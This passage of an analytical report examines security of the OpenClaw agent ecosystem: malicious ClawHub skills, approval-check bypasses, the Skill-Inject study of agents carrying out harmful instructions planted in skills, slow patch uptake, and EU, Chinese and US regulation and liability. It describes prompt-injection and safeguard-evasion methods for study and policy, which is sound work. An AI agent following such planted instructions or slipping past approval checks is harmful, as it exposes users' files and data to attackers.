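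Pandey and colleagues avoided this last problem by running all but three of their 6,309 skills, whether or not they looked suspicious. About half showed signs that they could use a shell, but only one in twelve was seen using one, because a single session covers only a small part of what most skills can do. The researchers therefore also read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that had been judged benign. They found no missed threats, so the true share of threats among the skills judged benign is probably below 2.1%. This fits the low estimates of malware much better than the idea that huge numbers of malicious skills remain hidden.

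### Stars, comments and removals

There is little sign that many ClawHub users examine the skills they install and report problems. If they did, the registry would depend less on scanners. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings in June had neither a star nor a comment. Stars are weak evidence of review, and only 1.72% of listings had a comment.

Many of these skills could do a lot of damage. Of the 64,324 whose text Xiong and Zhang could read, 85.06% showed signs of at least one privileged action, most often running shell commands or using the network. The signs are so broad that a web address in the instructions can count as network access, so the true share is probably lower. But even if a third of the matches were wrong, more than half of the skills would still be worth checking carefully.

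Users don't seem to be ignoring powerful skills in particular. Listings with a comment showed signs of 2.9 kinds of privileged action on average, compared with 2.3 for those with neither stars nor comments. There are far more skills than people willing to discuss them. A paid reviewer would need about three to seven years to read only the 24,148 flagged skills, at 15 to 30 minutes each.

Registries act when researchers bring them good evidence. Liu and colleagues reported 157 skills, and the maintainers had removed 147 of them by the time the researchers submitted their paper. They later removed the other ten or took them out of the index. But some malicious skills had been available for up to three months before anyone reported them, and removing a listing doesn't delete the copies on people's computers.

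Removals also make later counts harder to interpret. When Liu and colleagues collected skills in December 2025, 7,353 entries, about 17% of those they found, led to repositories that no longer existed. Some developers may just have tidied up their accounts, but malicious skills were probably more likely than others to disappear, and nobody can now check how many of the missing skills were harmful.

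## Whether safeguards hold after customisation, in open and closed agents

Scanners will miss some harmful skills, so users also depend on safeguards that apply once an agent opens one. But users add plugins, fork harnesses and switch models, so a safeguard that worked in the developer's tests may be weaker or missing in a customised version.

### What a plugin, a fork or a new model can change

An agent has safeguards in four places. The model's developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. The company that runs the model can filter requests and responses on its servers. The harness asks the user to approve risky actions, and the user's settings determine which tools the agent has and whether it runs in a sandbox.

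| Safeguard | Effect of a plugin | Effect of a fork | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Can't alter it, but can add misleading text to what the model reads | Can't alter a closed model | Replaces it completely |
| Provider's filters | Can't switch them off | Can't switch them off | Replaces them, or removes them if the model runs on the user's machine |
| Approval prompts | A skill can't rewrite them, but a code plugin can | Can remove them | Leaves them in place, but changes which actions the agent attempts |
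| User's settings | Can alter them if the agent can write to the settings files | Can come with different defaults | Leaves them in place |

While an agent runs on a closed model, outsiders can't change the model's training or the filters on the provider's servers, but they can switch the agent to another model. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) explain in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that OpenClaw's design lets people replace the model without changing the rest of the harness. A code plugin can also replace the model.

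KimiClaw, a commercial service that the Chinese company Moonshot built on OpenClaw, has a list of forbidden terms on its website, and the site refuses to send any user message that contains the path of a sensitive system file. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as checking messages from users, so the same path in a skill's instructions would probably get through.

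OpenClaw's approval step had a different weakness. The harness kept a list of approved commands and checked the text of each new command against it. Suwansathit and colleagues describe several unrelated ways to disguise a command so that it passed this check. They also found three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let an attacker run code on the user's computer without logging in. Someone who tested one safeguard at a time could easily have missed this combination. The sandbox would not necessarily have contained an attack, because its strength depended entirely on the user's configuration.

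Wang and colleagues ran 205 attack tests on OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it to measure how much the model and the harness each affect whether attacks succeed. None of the attempts to make OpenClaw send data out succeeded when it used GPT-5.4-Mini, but 20% did when it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Attacks that spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time when Kimi K2.5 ran in OpenClaw and 67% of the time when it ran in KimiClaw, even though KimiClaw has a keyword filter.

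There were about 16 tests for each of the 13 kinds of attack, so 20% probably means only a few successes. The gap between the harnesses is harder to explain by chance. Wang and colleagues attribute it to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive runtime settings. A company that packages OpenClaw as a finished product can therefore make it less safe, even with the same model.

### A million configurations

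A safety test of one model in one harness says little about other combinations, and plugins multiply the combinations. If a user can switch each of 20 plugins on or off, the number of possible configurations is

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

Testing each of about a million agent configurations for one minute would take about two years. Adding a choice of five models and three sandbox settings would raise the number of configurations to nearly 16 million.

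Testers don't need to try every combination of plugins if harm depends on only a few plugins at a time. Twenty plugins form 190 pairs, and eight well-chosen configurations cover every pair in all four combinations of on and off. But the vet's agent became dangerous only when three particular plugins were enabled together, and the attack also depended on the text of a review. A tester who enabled all three plugins but never posted a hostile review would have found nothing wrong.

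One clean run is also weak evidence, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Even after 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The configuration also keeps changing. If a user has 20 plugins and each is updated once a month, the configuration changes about every day and a half.

Some safeguards are mostly unaffected by the number of possible configurations. A sandbox without network access blocks a script's connection whichever skills the user has installed, so its developers can test the block once for each version of the sandbox. Code plugins are an exception, because OpenClaw runs them outside the sandbox. The number of configurations matters most for safeguards that rely on the model to recognise a bad instruction, because every skill can add text that influences the model's judgement.

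### How often agents follow harmful instructions in skills

In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement directly by adding harmful instructions to 23 skills. Thirty of the instructions were ones no agent should ever follow, such as deleting all the user's files. Another 41 could be legitimate or harmful depending on the situation, such as copying a document to a backup server. The researchers then gave agents ordinary tasks that called for these skills, in 202 combinations of instruction and task, and checked whether the agents carried out the added instructions. The agents ran in their vendors' own harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

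The table gives the results for the obviously harmful instructions. The last column shows how many of them the agent followed at least once when the researchers varied the skill, the task and the position of the instruction.

| Model | Followed in a single run | Followed at least once in several runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 63.9% |
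| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

A user could more than double the risk by switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2-Codex in the same harness, without changing any plugins or forking the code. Larger models weren't reliably safer, since Anthropic's smallest model followed the fewest instructions in a single run.

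Repeating the attack seems to have helped little. If Opus 4.5 had failed independently 15.9% of the time, it would have followed about 58% of the instructions at least once in five runs. It followed 16.7%, so it seems to have followed mostly the same few each time. The comparison is rough because the two columns use different sets of instructions, but it suggests that developers could remove much of the remaining risk by finding those few.

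The models had more trouble with the ambiguous instructions, following between 41% and 79% of them when given no guidance. Some of this may be reasonable, because an agent can't know whether a company has approved a backup server. Schmotz and colleagues therefore also added a rule to the agent's standing instructions that clearly prohibited the action. Averaged over three models, this reduced the rate from about 47% to 26%. But when the attacker also controlled part of the skill's description, which the model reads in every session, the rate with the rule in place rose to about 44%, cancelling most of the protection the user's rule had provided.

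A model's training can also only protect against what the model reads. Agents carried out 63% of the obviously harmful actions when these were in a script, compared with 54% when they were in the instructions, partly because models often ran scripts without checking them. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they generated malicious skills to test scanners and loaded them into a real coding agent. The intended harm occurred with 94.5% of the skills that relied on malicious code and 75.8% of those that relied on persuading the model. These figures overstate how easily an ordinary attack succeeds, because the process that generated the skills used failed attempts to improve later ones.

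Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may resist such instructions better. But Schmotz and colleagues used fairly simple attacks and did not tailor them to each model. Their rates also apply only after a harmful skill is installed and in use. The user with ten random skills has a 1.6% chance of having a malicious one. If the agent follows a harmful instruction 16% of the time, the chance that this user has a malicious skill and is harmed by using it once is about 1 in 400. At 68%, it is about 1 in 90.

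### How repairs reach installations and forks

When a maintainer fixes a flaw in OpenClaw, users are still exposed until they install the new version. Users of a fork must also wait for its owner to adopt the fix. If each of OpenClaw's 50 or so derivatives had a 90% chance of adopting a given fix within a month, about five would still have the flaw at the end of it.

Before version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw could install a plugin even if the security scan had failed, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The maintainers fixed this on 31 March, but the fix did not protect users who kept running the February version.

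OpenClaw users had many fixes to install. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May. Disclosure peaked between 17 and 28 February, when 150 advisories appeared, more than 12 a day, while the maintainers were still merging repairs for the previous wave. The rate was about 5 a day from the start of March to mid-April. In *ASTELD*, Li and colleagues instead treat the nine tracker entries of 18 to 21 March as the peak, but their count is less complete.

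Only 28 of the 470 advisories concerned the distribution of plugins and skills. More than half were about the Gateway or the connections to messaging apps, so even a user who had never installed a community plugin needed most of the updates. (Malicious skills on ClawHub don't appear in these numbers, because an advisory describes a flaw in OpenClaw itself.)

In an open project, attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it corrected. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* recovered the flawed code for 446 of 602 advisories by tracing them to the public changes that had fixed the flaws. The purpose was to gather material for testing security tools, but an attacker could do the same and then look for people who hadn't updated.

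Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that anyone could reach 21,639 OpenClaw installations over the internet on 31 January 2026. About a week later, the security company SecurityScorecard had found 40,214, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* adds that attackers could have run their own code on 12,812 of them, or about 32%. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports from the same scan that 63% of deployments were exploitable, so the two figures presumably use different definitions.

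Many of these installations were out of date. On 29 January, the maintainers released a fix for a serious flaw that let an attacker take control of an agent after its user clicked one link. Five days later, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) counted more than 17,500 exposed installations that still had the flaw. HEAL Security, citing SecurityScorecard's data, reported that 78% of exposed installations ran older versions. These measurements came within days of the fix, so they don't show how many people eventually updated.

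Later scans don't settle this either. SecurityScorecard's count reached 135,000 in February, while Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. longform.social (2026) points out that the two companies identify installations differently, so the number may not have fallen. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI into an Attack Surface*, a researcher says that exposure usually declines after the first scan, but that OpenClaw's grew because so many new people were installing it. All of these scans miss agents on home computers that can't be reached directly from the internet, which is probably how most people run OpenClaw.

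The best long-term evidence comes from Ollama, an open-source program for running models locally. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet addresses with outdated versions after fixes for five flaws. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses later had a fixed version. Another 30% to 65% disappeared, and 882 to 1,796 new addresses appeared with versions older than the fix. Some people may have updated and then changed address, but outdated installations seem to disappear mostly when their owners shut them down or move them. If OpenClaw's users behave similarly, a quick fix by the maintainers protects new users much more than existing ones.

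### Whether closed agents are safer

A company with a closed agent can often update it for everyone at once, so slow repairs should be less of a problem. But closed code can still have security flaws. The security researcher Ari Marzouk tested AI coding editors and assistants over six months in 2025. *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that every product he tested was vulnerable. He found more than 30 vulnerabilities, at least 24 of which received numbers in the public CVE catalogue.

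The list includes closed products such as Cursor and Claude Code, and open-source ones such as Cline and Roo Code. In each case, the developers had added an agent to an existing code editor and assumed that the editor's old features were still safe, although an agent could now use them on an attacker's behalf. Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that he was most surprised that the same attacks worked on every editor he tested. Holzbauer and colleagues mention two more problems in Claude Code, one that let attackers run code and one that exposed users' access keys.

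The gap between these 24 vulnerabilities and OpenClaw's 602 advisories doesn't show that closed agents are safer. Marzouk divided his time between many products and couldn't read the code of the closed ones, while large numbers of people with AI tools searched OpenClaw, a single program whose code is public.

OpenAI's GPT Store gives a better idea of how a company controls outsiders' additions to a closed product. People use it to publish custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, files and connections to outside services. OpenAI reviews each one before publication and runs it on its own servers. In *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 755,297 custom GPTs between March and October 2024 and found that 2,051 (0.27%) violated OpenAI's policies. They judged each GPT by its name, description and suggested opening questions, so they could detect violations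 only when builders were fairly open about their purpose. In a separate check, they found 446 GPTs that displayed links to malicious websites, some of which posed as trading platforms.

Researchers get a much higher number if they ask custom GPTs to break the rules. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs this way and found that 58.7% gave at least one response that violated OpenAI's policies. The GPTs were for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where violations are likely. The ordinary GPT-4 and GPT-4o models gave many of the same responses. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most of the violations came from the models, and that customisation tended to make existing weaknesses worse instead of creating new ones. OpenAI would still have had this problem if it had reviewed every custom GPT perfectly. But it could reduce the problem across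 the whole store by improving one model, which no OpenClaw maintainer can do.

Neither percentage is comparable with the share of malicious skills on ClawHub. A custom GPT that writes students' essays violates a policy, but it doesn't steal passwords and has no direct access to the files on the user's computer.

Shen and colleagues' study also shows how quickly a company can withdraw plugins. They reported 1,804 GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 (73%) were gone two weeks later. Once OpenAI removes a GPT, nobody can use it, whereas ClawHub can't delete the copies of a skill that people have already downloaded. Builders can still replace a removed GPT, and five did, including one who changed little in the title besides dropping the word "jailbroken".

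All 1,804 were in the store despite OpenAI's review, and the largest wave of removals that Shen and colleagues observed came only after they reported them to OpenAI. OpenAI's control was thus most effective when outsiders told it where to look, which is harder for them to do with a closed product. Researchers can't read a custom GPT's instructions, so they have to talk to it and guess why it responds as it does. OpenAI also limits how many messages an account can send, and Shen and colleagues calculated that sending one message to every GPT would therefore take years. By contrast, anyone can download a ClawHub skill and read all of it, which is how researchers examined tens of thousands of them.

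Central control gets known problems fixed sooner, while open code helps outsiders find problems that nobody has noticed yet. Someone who never installs updates probably benefits more from central control, but a company with its own security staff may prefer code it can inspect and repair itself. An open-source agent could offer both benefits if its harness updated itself by default and disabled any skill that the registry had withdrawn. Users who distrusted these features could turn them off or make a fork without them, but most people keep the default settings.

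Nobody appears to have compared open and closed agents under the same conditions. Schmotz and colleagues ran each model only in its vendor's harness, and Wang and colleagues compared OpenClaw only with products built on it. Since OpenClaw and Claude Code read the same skill format, researchers could put the same harmful skills into both, with the same Claude model and equally strict settings, and count how often each agent did harm and how often it finished the user's task. Comparing repairs would be harder, because researchers would have to measure the time from the first report of a flaw until most users had the fix, and companies rarely publish which versions their customers run.

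## Who is responsible for a harmful plugin

When an agent leaks a company's data, the cause may be a single line in a volunteer's script that several other parties could have caught. Suppose the vet publishes her vaccination skill on ClawHub for free. While testing it, she had the script send a copy of every report to her own web page to check the format, and she forgot to remove that step. An employee of a company with 12 animal clinics installs the skill on a work laptop. Over two months, the agent files 3,000 reports with the regional authority, and the script posts a copy of each, including the owners' names and addresses, on the vet's page, which anyone can open.

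Nobody in this case meant any harm. A thief who wrote the same line would have committed a crime, but the company might never identify the thief.

### What each party could have prevented

The vet could have prevented the leak most easily by deleting the line. She could also have tested the skill with made-up animals and asked someone to read the script. But she isn't a programmer, and if an agent wrote the script for her, she may not have known what to look for.

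ClawHub scans each new version of a skill, and the scan might have flagged the second address. But the skill is meant to send reports over the internet, so the extra upload looks much like the legitimate one. After the leak, ClawHub could remove the skill and warn the people who had installed it, but its installation records are incomplete, so some users would never hear about it.

The foundation behind OpenClaw chooses the default settings, which leave the sandbox off. A sandbox that let the script contact only the authority's website would have blocked the copies.

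The model provider could probably have done the least to prevent the harm, because the model may never have read the script and the copies went straight from the laptop to the vet's page. The provider would be more responsible if the faulty step had been in SKILL.md, which the model does read.

The employer could have banned OpenClaw, offered a managed version with approved skills, or limited which client records the agent could open. To do any of this, it had to know that staff were using the program. Walt Powell, a security adviser at the IT company CDW, told Infosecurity Magazine that developers often install OpenClaw without formal review. He said that company-managed AI platforms come with central logging, selected connectors and staff accounts, while OpenClaw has only the protections of the computer it runs on.

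The employee could have read the skill first, as OpenClaw advises. An employee who can't read Python, such as a receptionist, would have learned little from the script but could still have asked the IT department.

Several of these people could each have stopped the leak alone, so identifying who caused it doesn't settle who should pay. In practice, the company probably pays. OpenClaw's licence, like most open-source licences, disclaims liability for damage, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, makes the company responsible for protecting its clients' data, whoever wrote the software. The company could sue the vet, but she may not have the money.

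### Free software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Someone's duties under it depend mainly on whether they supply the software commercially.

| Situation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The vet gives her skill away | Outside the Act |
| A colleague contributes a correction to it | Outside the Act |
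| The vet charges for it | Manufacturer |
| ClawHub hosts it for free | Not a distributor through hosting alone |
| The foundation maintains the free harness | Probably an open-source software steward |
| A company sells an agent built on OpenClaw | Manufacturer |

It is unclear whether a skill without scripts counts as software at all, since it may consist entirely of instructions in English.

Free software can count as commercially supplied if its publisher uses it to make money from other products or services, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted on 27 July. Money-radar, the free skill that earned its publisher referral commissions, would probably meet this test. A donation link wouldn't make the vet a manufacturer unless people effectively had to donate to get the skill. The guidance isn't legally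 binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the Act.

An open-source software steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* calls the Apache Software Foundation a very probable example. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit too. One sign of intended commercial use, according to the Act's preamble, is that companies build a project into their own products and regularly contribute to its development, as Microsoft does with OpenClaw.

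Stewards must write a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission notes that they don't face administrative fines for breaking these rules. The foundation's duties as a steward would mostly concern OpenClaw itself. It's hard to argue that the foundation keeps each of the tens of thousands of skills on ClawHub viable, so the vet's skill would probably have no steward.

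Manufacturers have much heavier duties. They must sell products with a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and generally fix flaws for at least five years. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that sold OpenClaw with the sandbox switched off might struggle to defend that as a secure default.

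A manufacturer that builds someone else's open-source component into its product also has to exercise due diligence, for example by checking the component's update history, searching vulnerability databases or running additional tests. If the manufacturer finds a flaw, it must fix the flaw and inform the maintainers.

This duty covers components that a manufacturer adds while designing and developing a product. The seller of a commercial agent would have to check the vet's skill if it came with the agent, but probably not if the clinic's employee added it later from ClawHub. The seller must still limit the product's attack surface, which arguably includes the plugin system. It is hard to predict how strictly authorities will apply this requirement to community plugins.

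In the clinic case, the company used the free version of OpenClaw and sold nothing, so nobody involved counts as a manufacturer of the harness or the skill. The Act would change the company's position very little.

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its duties begin in stages:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
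| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers' other duties, and all duties of stewards |

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which the EU's cybersecurity agency updated in October 2026, confirms that stewards don't have to report until December 2027. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The reporting duty also covers products already on sale, while most other requirements apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027.

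### Product liability and the AI Act

The people whose addresses leaked might seek compensation under a separate EU directive on product liability. It requires manufacturers to pay for damage from defective products even if they are not at fault, and a lack of security updates can count as a defect. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 but excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, so the clinic company couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

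Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. An employer that used an OpenClaw agent to shortlist job applicants, for example, could not rely on the exemption, because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Under the transparency rules, systems that talk to people must be designed so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, which could matter for an agent that answers a clinic's messages on WhatsApp.

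The Act has a different exemption for models. Developers who release a general-purpose model under an open licence and publish its weights can skip some of the required documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

The AI Act would add little in the vet's case. Filing vaccination reports for animals isn't a high-risk use, and the fault was in an ordinary script that would have leaked the same data without any AI.

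### Chinese restrictions and subsidies

In March 2026, Chinese authorities warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps, so that the devices could undergo security checks. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reports that the ban also covered some employees' personal phones. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them, according to Parashuraman's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

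The national vulnerability database warned that connecting chat apps to OpenClaw could give it excessive access to files, according to 3DTested's *China restricts OpenClaw on state devices*. A state research academy also planned to start trials of trustworthiness standards for agents in late March.

In the same month, local governments competed to attract OpenClaw developers. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft support measures on 7 March, and a high-tech zone in Wuxi followed two days later. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) lists project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) and seed funding of up to 10 million yuan in Shenzhen, and subsidies of up to 5 million yuan in Wuxi. Fortune (2026) describes Longgang's 10 million yuan as grants for "one-person companies", whose founder is the only shareholder. *China's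 OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) reports that six districts published draft packages within a week, some worth up to 20 million yuan per recipient.

KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports that Longgang also held an OpenClaw conference on 14 March, where Moonshot engineers installed the program for free. In *China’s OpenClaw boom*, China Policy found no unified central policy at the time and thought the authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments.

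The restrictions and subsidies can coexist, because a government can keep an agent away from bank records and still pay start-ups to build products with it. Some officials could even use a similar tool if someone else managed it. Shenzhen Government Online describes an assistant nicknamed "Government Lobster" that runs inside the government's external network and relies on its existing cloud security.

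A ban on office installations would have prevented the clinic's leak if staff had obeyed it, but the reported notices went to state bodies. Staff from a private clinic company could have attended the conference and left with OpenClaw installed.

### American work on agent security

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a less direct approach. It develops standards and guidance that are generally voluntary for companies. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked industry, academics and security researchers how to develop and deploy agents securely, with responses due on 9 March (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, 2026).

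In February, CAISI launched a broader programme with NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026). CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists its three parts: supporting American participation in international standards bodies, encouraging open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research on agents' security and identity. Another part of NIST asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* mentions plans for technical guidelines, reference designs and meetings with particular industries from April.

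Better agent identity would have let the company see which requests to its client database came from the agent and which employee had authorised them. That would help investigators, but the script would still have sent its copies of the clinic's client records, because the agent had permission to read them. Guidance on authorisation could prevent such leaks if it led developers to limit where an agent may send data as well as what it may read.

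Voluntary standards can still affect who pays for the harm a plugin causes. A company could require its suppliers to follow them, or a court could compare the company's precautions with them. Neither would put much pressure on a volunteer who has no contract with the people using her skill.

### The dispute over duties on volunteers

Open-source developers have campaigned to keep such pressure off volunteers. After the Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, several organisations warned of a "chilling effect on open source software development", according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Bursell (2025) recalls in *OSS and the CRA* that it took about two years of lobbying to get special treatment for open source into the law. He co-chairs a policy group at the Open Source Security Foundation, so he speaks for one side of the argument.

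They worry that people will stop publishing if sharing their work for free can lead to fines or lawsuits. Others might publish anonymously or on a site outside the EU, where users could still download their work but would find it harder to contact them about a flaw. Legal duties would also fall mainly on honest people. The ClawHavoc attackers were already breaking the law, and another rule would hardly have stopped them.

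How many volunteers would really leave is unknown. Lawmakers changed the proposal before it could take effect, so the prediction never faced a test.

Critics of the exemption can reply that someone always bears the loss, possibly someone who had no say. The clinics' clients didn't choose the skill or even know that the company used an agent. The exemption also gives the vet no financial reason to check her work, although she could do so more easily than anyone else.

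Some invented numbers show why both sides have a point. Suppose 30 practices use the skill, which saves each of them €2,000 a year. Each has a 1% chance a year of a leak that costs €100,000, so together they can expect to lose €30,000 a year. A yearly security review costs €1,000 and halves the risk. It would therefore save

$$30 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 \times €100{,}000 = €15{,}000$$

With the review, the skill has a net benefit of €44,000 a year: €60,000 in savings, minus €15,000 in remaining losses and €1,000 for the review. If the vet had to pay for every leak, she would have good reason to get the review, but she could still expect €15,000 a year in claims over a skill that earns her nothing. She would almost certainly withdraw it, and the practices would lose the €44,000.

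If she is exempt, the skill stays available but she may not pay for the review. No single practice would pay for it either, because each would save only €500. If all 30 practices split the cost, each would pay about €33, but somebody would have to organise that. A registry or a veterinary association could, which is a reason to look beyond the author when assigning duties.

### Duties on registries and commercial users

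Registries have access to every skill they host and can act for all users at once. The mandatory vetting that Liu and colleagues call for could become a legal duty for registries, and the law could perhaps also require them to verify publishers' identities and warn users when a skill turns out to be harmful.

The Cyber Resilience Act already covers distributors, businesses that pass on other people's products. They must act with due care, stop supplying a product they have reason to think breaks the rules, and tell the authorities about significant risks. Lawmakers could extend some of these duties to large registries that host software for free. Distributors must also check that a product carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it complies with EU rules, but lawmakers couldn't simply copy that duty because a free skill outside the Act has no CE mark.

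Volunteers run some registries too. In *CPANSec comments to Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act*, Nilsen describes the host of CPAN, an archive of Perl code, as a hobby project "neither interested or capable of doing anything more than hosting". He sees a need for a separate legal role for a "supporting entity" that helps a platform's projects without being their publisher.

Nvidia and VirusTotal help ClawHub screen skills, so it is better able to meet a screening duty than a registry without such help. The duty could therefore depend on a registry's size or commercial backing. But strict rules for large registries might push authors towards GitHub or smaller sites, and a registry facing fines might delete every flagged skill, including the many that are harmless.

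Placing duties on companies that sell or use agents avoids some of these problems. A company earns money or saves work with the agent, can restrict it, and usually knows which data it handles. The EU has moved in this direction by requiring due diligence from manufacturers. Its older NIS2 directive also places responsibility on certain organisations that use open-source software, without directly regulating the projects (Brussels Signal, 2025).

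But a company with 12 animal clinics can't assess software as well as a bank can. If it had to examine every plugin, it would probably allow only those from well-known publishers, and the vet would lose users even though no law applied to her. Similarly, Brussels Signal reports that open-source contributors warned that Europe's reliance on formal standards could shift policymaking away from developers and towards large institutions. Strict duties might also lead staff to install agents secretly, as some already do.

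Sharing the cost of checks would help smaller companies. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the Commission create voluntary programmes for attesting that open-source software meets certain security requirements. Developers, users or public authorities could pay for an assessment, so the 30 practices could have the vet's skill checked without asking her for money. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, wants maintainers to get basic attestations for free. It also wants the programmes to stay voluntary and manufacturers to remain liable for their own risk assessments.

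Employees could still install skills that have no attestation, and a skill that changes every month would need frequent checks. Public money could pay for some of this work. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* includes a maintenance fund for software on a list of critical dependencies. OpenClaw might one day qualify if enough European organisations relied on it, but a vaccination skill with 30 users almost certainly wouldn't.
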